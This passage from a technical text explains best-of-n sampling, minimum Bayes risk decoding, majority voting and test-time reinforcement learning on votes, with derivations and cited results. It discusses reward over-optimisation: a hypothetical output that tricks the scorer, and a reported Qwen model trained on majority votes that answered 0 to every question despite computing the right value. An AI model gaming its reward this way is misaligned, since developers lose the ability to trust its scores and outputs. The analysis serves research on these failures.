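The weak arithmetic result fits the derivation, but it doesn't prove that mismatched endings are the cause. The large tuned model may also have learned more from its own tuning than the small one could. In data-science programming, adding the large model gave worse results than using the small specialist alone. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that larger-scale general pretraining doesn't help once a model has specialised.

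They also point out that the same sum can be grouped differently:

z_small tuned + (z_large − z_small untuned)

The sampler can be read as following a reward for tuned behaviour, with the large untuned model as the reference, or a reward for the large model's knowledge, with the small tuned model as the reference. The second reward is the contrast between the large and small untuned models, which is the reward used in contrastive decoding. Both readings give every token the same probability, so we cannot tell from the sampler's outputs which reward it follows.

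## Best-of-n, voting and minimum-risk selection

Selection methods draw several complete outputs and keep one, without changing the model's predictions. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores them with a reward model or another scorer, and returns the one with the highest score. A developer chose this score, so it is not a hidden reward. But best-of-n optimises a different function of the output, which nobody specified, rather than exactly optimising the score with a KL penalty.

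### The reward is the logarithm of the rank

Let F(x) be the share of the model's own samples that score below x. This is the rank of x, so an output with a rank of 0.9 beats 90 per cent of samples. Assume for now that the outputs are so varied that no two of the n samples coincide or tie. Best-of-n returns x if one of the draws produces x and the other n − 1 all score lower, which they do with probability F(x)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws can be the winner, so

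q(x) = n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · p(x) = n · p(x) · exp[(n − 1) · log F(x)]

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that this is the tilted distribution for the reward log F(x), with p as the reference model and β = 1/(n − 1). The distribution claim is exactly true for this reward. The scorer and the model determine the reward before any selection, and changing n changes only β.

The ranks of ordinary samples spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the ranks u of best-of-n outputs have density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Two standard results follow:

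win rate = ∫ u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n + 1)

KL(q‖p) = log n + (n − 1) ∫ log u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = log n − (n − 1)/n

The win rate is the probability that the chosen output beats one ordinary sample.

With n = 4, β is 1/3, the win rate is 80 per cent and the KL divergence is 0.64. The chosen output comes from the top quarter of the model's samples 68 per cent of the time and from the bottom half 6 per cent of the time. The average log rank rises from −1 to −0.25. Subtracting the KL penalty gives an objective of −0.46, the highest any distribution can achieve, compared with −1 for the unchanged model.

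The logarithm penalises low ranks heavily. Moving from a rank of 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.30 to the reward, but moving from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.10. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-n mainly avoids bad outputs rather than seeking exceptional ones. They also note that changing the scores has no effect as long as their order stays the same.

### When outputs repeat

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, widely stated as an equality, is only an upper bound, and that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2 = 0.69, whereas the formula gives 3.62 at n = 100. The win rate, with ties counted as half, cannot exceed 75 per cent. The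 formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the n samples rarely include the same one twice. This is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for a question like "What is the capital of France?"

The distribution claim is also weaker when the same output can be drawn more than once. If no two different outputs tie, the exact probability of selecting x is the share of samples scoring no higher than x, raised to the power n, minus F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the share scoring lower than x. The half-hidden dog, the park picture and the close-up have original probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Best-of-2 changes these to 0.25, 0.31 and 0.44, and best-of-4 to 0.06, 0.25 and 0.68. In the fitted reward, the gap between the close-up and the half-hidden dog is 1.37 times the gap between the park picture and the half-hidden dog at n = 2, and 1.47 times at n = 4. Because this ratio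 changes, though only slightly, no single reward accounts for both cases.

### How close best-of-n comes to the raw score

For a given prompt, best-of-n and tilting by the raw score both multiply p(x) by a factor that depends only on the score. Outputs with equal scores therefore keep their relative frequencies under both methods, which differ only in how they spread probability across scores. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) prove in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that tilting by the rank itself, rather than its logarithm, gives the highest possible win rate at any given KL divergence.

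The next table compares the three when the model's scores follow N(0, 1). Both tilts have the same KL divergence as best-of-4.

| | Average score | Win rate | Average log rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0 | 50.0% | −1 |
| Tilted by raw score | 1.13 | 78.7% | −0.31 |
| Tilted by rank | 1.07 | 80.4% | −0.26 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.03 | 80.0% | −0.25 |

Each distribution is the best for its own objective and close to the best for the others. Gui and colleagues find that the win rate of best-of-n is less than one percentage point below the highest possible at every n.

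Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show that for a single draw from a continuous distribution, best-of-n exactly matches the raw-score tilt only if F is an exponential function of the score up to some maximum. The score is then a log rank, up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

For long texts, best-of-n can approximately match the raw-score tilt. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) studies texts of m independent tokens whose score is a sum over the tokens. The number of samples grows with the length, as n = exp(mδ), and best-of-n is compared with the raw-score tilt that has a KL divergence of mδ from the model. As m increases, the KL divergence per token between the two tends to zero, and both methods choose texts with nearly the same average score per token. Balasundaram and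 Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

This is a weak kind of convergence, because the total divergence may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the text. It also requires a very large number of samples, about 22,000 for a text of 100 tokens with δ = 0.1. In addition, a judgement such as "this proof is correct" is not a sum of local scores. Simulations by Yang and colleagues are more encouraging. For random models with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence stayed below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000.

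Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n for large n by a raw-score tilt with β close to σ/√(2 log n), where σ is the spread of the scores. Squaring the number of samples therefore multiplies the strength of the tilt, 1/β, by only about 1.4.

Drawing samples until one passes a fixed threshold takes fewer draws on average than best-of-n for the same win rate, but it changes the model's output distribution more. If 40 per cent of samples pass, this method needs 2.5 draws on average and matches the 80 per cent win rate of best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues show that its KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the pass rate, which is 0.92 here, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. Like truncation, this method acts as a constraint.

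Developers can also train a model to imitate best-of-n, so that it needs to generate only one sample. Sessa and colleagues do this in stages, using the fact that the best of two best-of-2 outputs has the same distribution as best-of-4. On Google's Gemma models, this achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning.

### Over-optimisation as n grows

All these results measure success by the scorer's standard. Suppose one output in 1,000 is worthless but tricks the scorer into giving it the top score, and the true quality of every other output equals its rank.

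| n | Chance of choosing the trick | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 |

Quality peaks at n = 31. After that, the growing risk of drawing the trick outweighs the small remaining improvement among honest outputs.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in the role of the human judges. Its preferences served as training data for smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then selected outputs with a proxy and recorded the scores from the large model. For best-of-n, these "gold" scores followed

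gold reward = a·d − b·d², with d = √KL

so they rose until d = a/(2b) and then fell. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, which makes it a real prediction. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores.

If a proxy's errors were independent noise with a bell-shaped distribution, selecting for a high proxy score would yield less gold reward than the score indicated, but the gold reward would never fall as selection became stronger. Gao and colleagues infer from the decline in gold reward that such noise is not the full explanation. Errors concentrated among high-scoring outputs, like the trick in the example, would produce this decline.

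Reinforcement learning against the same proxies also over-optimised, but used far more KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how hard two methods optimise. At equal proxy scores, the methods' results were much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that a newer scaling law, which also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, fits both best-of-n and tilting. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters.

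Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the decline can be unavoidable. Let ε² be the scorer's average squared error on ordinary samples. Apart from constants and logarithms, the gap in true reward between a good target model and best-of-n is at most

C/n + √(n·ε²)

where C measures how far the target is from the original model. The first term falls as more samples make a good output available. The second grows because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely as before, including outputs that the scorer badly overrates. For some combinations of model and scorer, the loss really does grow this fast.

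Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which averages the squared change in probability. The optimal distribution is then

q(x) = p(x) · max(0, [r(x) − λ]/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weight on an output grows in proportion to its score, instead of exponentially as in an ordinary tilt. In the example of the trick, setting β = 0.02 limits every weight to about 10. The trick then appears about 1 per cent of the time and the average quality is about 0.92. That is slightly worse than best-of-31, but it does not decline when the program draws more samples. Huang and colleagues approximate this distribution by randomly accepting or rejecting samples. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n became less accurate at large n while their method did not. A developer still has to choose β, and the best value depends on the scorer's unknown error.

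### Selecting the most typical output

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding needs no reward model. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, describe it as choosing the candidate with the lowest expected error instead of the highest probability. The user supplies a measure u(x, y) of how good x would be if y were the right answer, such as the similarity of two translations. Ideally, y would come from the distribution of human answers. As *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) explains, that distribution is unknown, so samples from the model take its place. The score of a candidate is

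S(x) = E_p[u(x, y)] ≈ average of u(x, y) over the sampled answers y

If the program could compute each candidate's average similarity S exactly, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection would be best-of-n with S as the scorer, and its implicit reward would be the logarithm of a candidate's rank by S. In practice, the same few samples often serve as both candidates and references, so the ranking is noisy.

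This reward behaves differently from log-probability. An empty translation may be the most probable single text, but its average similarity to the other samples is close to zero. A good translation scores higher because it resembles the many samples that express the same meaning in slightly different words. Bertsch and colleagues report reliable gains of several points across many tasks, and show that several methods developed under other names are special cases of MBR.

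Favouring typical outputs can also reduce the effect of errors in a reward model. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) adds an MBR term to the reward model's score. An output that exploits a flaw in the reward model is often unlike the other samples, so the term penalises it. The term would also penalise an answer that differs from the others because it is much better.

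### Majority voting

For questions with short answers, let u(x, y) be 1 if the two texts reach the same final answer and 0 otherwise. S(x) is then the share of samples that agree with x, and MBR becomes majority voting. The implicit reward is the model's total probability for a final answer, summed over every line of reasoning that leads to it. An answer with 40 derivations, each with probability 0.01, beats an answer with one derivation of probability 0.05, even though that single derivation is more probable than any of the 40.

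In a simple example, voting raises average agreement, which supports the improvement claim for agreement, but it is not a tilt by any fixed reward, which refutes the distribution claim. If three answers have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, three votes with random tie-breaking change them to 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16, and five votes to 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13. With three votes, the fitted reward places the first answer 2.7 times as far above the third as it places the second. With five votes, the ratio falls to 2.3, whereas a fixed reward would keep it constant even if the tilt became stronger.

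Agreement among samples is useful only if it indicates correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard guarantee that if each sample is independently correct with a probability above one half, the probability that the majority is correct approaches one as the number of votes grows. If each sample is correct with a probability of 0.6, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time with five votes and about 98 per cent with 101. But if there are only two possible answers and the correct one has a probability of 0.4, the majority of 101 votes is right only about 2 per cent of the time. More votes therefore improve accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is right and reduce it on the others.

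### Training on the vote

Reinforcement learning can make agreement an explicit reward rather than an implicit one. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question, took the most common as the label, and gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched it and 0 to the rest. They trained with GRPO directly on the test questions, without using the correct answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training. AMC is another mathematics competition.

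| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains are large in mathematics but small or absent on science questions. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on, so it did more than memorise its own votes.

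The trained models also became more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which would have been the limit if training only taught a model to give its original majority answer every time. Zuo and colleagues explain that the program takes a new vote at each step, so the labels improve along with the model. Learning from questions with correct votes may also change the model's answers to other questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that training on votes can resemble training on verified answers even when some of the votes are wrong. It also cites evidence that gains in label-free training can come from spurious rewards or from test questions that were already in the model's training data, so a higher score doesn't prove that agreement taught the model to reason.

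### Learning to agree on wrong answers

The reward is the same whether the consensus is correct or false. Suppose a wrong answer starts with 40 per cent of the probability, the right answer has 30 per cent, and many other answers share the rest. One round of tilting by the vote with β = 1 raises the wrong answer to 64 per cent and lowers the right one to 18 per cent. If the tilted model becomes the reference for another round, the wrong answer rises to 83 per cent and the right one falls to 8 per cent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the vote eventually gives a probability of 1 to the answer that was most likely at the start, whether or not it is correct. The proof covers only a single question, so it leaves out the transfer between questions that may explain why models can become more accurate than their original vote.

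A model can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions with majority votes as the reward. By step 846, its final answer was always 0. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0. Because every sample agreed, each received a reward of 1. This is a clear case of over-optimising agreement, since the model still produced the correct result in its working. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that majority-vote training sharply reduced the performance of three Qwen models.

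Researchers have proposed several ways to catch the problem early. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records, for each question, how large the majority is and how often the winning answer has changed recently, and intervenes when the correct answer seems at risk of disappearing. These signals need no labels, but when the majority is large and stable, they don't show whether the model has learned the right answer or a wrong one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole distribution of answers, because keeping only the winning answer discards all the model's information about the alternatives. This preserves minority answers for longer, but all the evidence still comes from the model.

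*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks answers with external tools, so a popular but false answer can lose the vote. This addresses the cause more directly because the reward no longer depends on agreement alone. It works only where a tool can check the answer, and in those cases a developer could often reward correctness directly.
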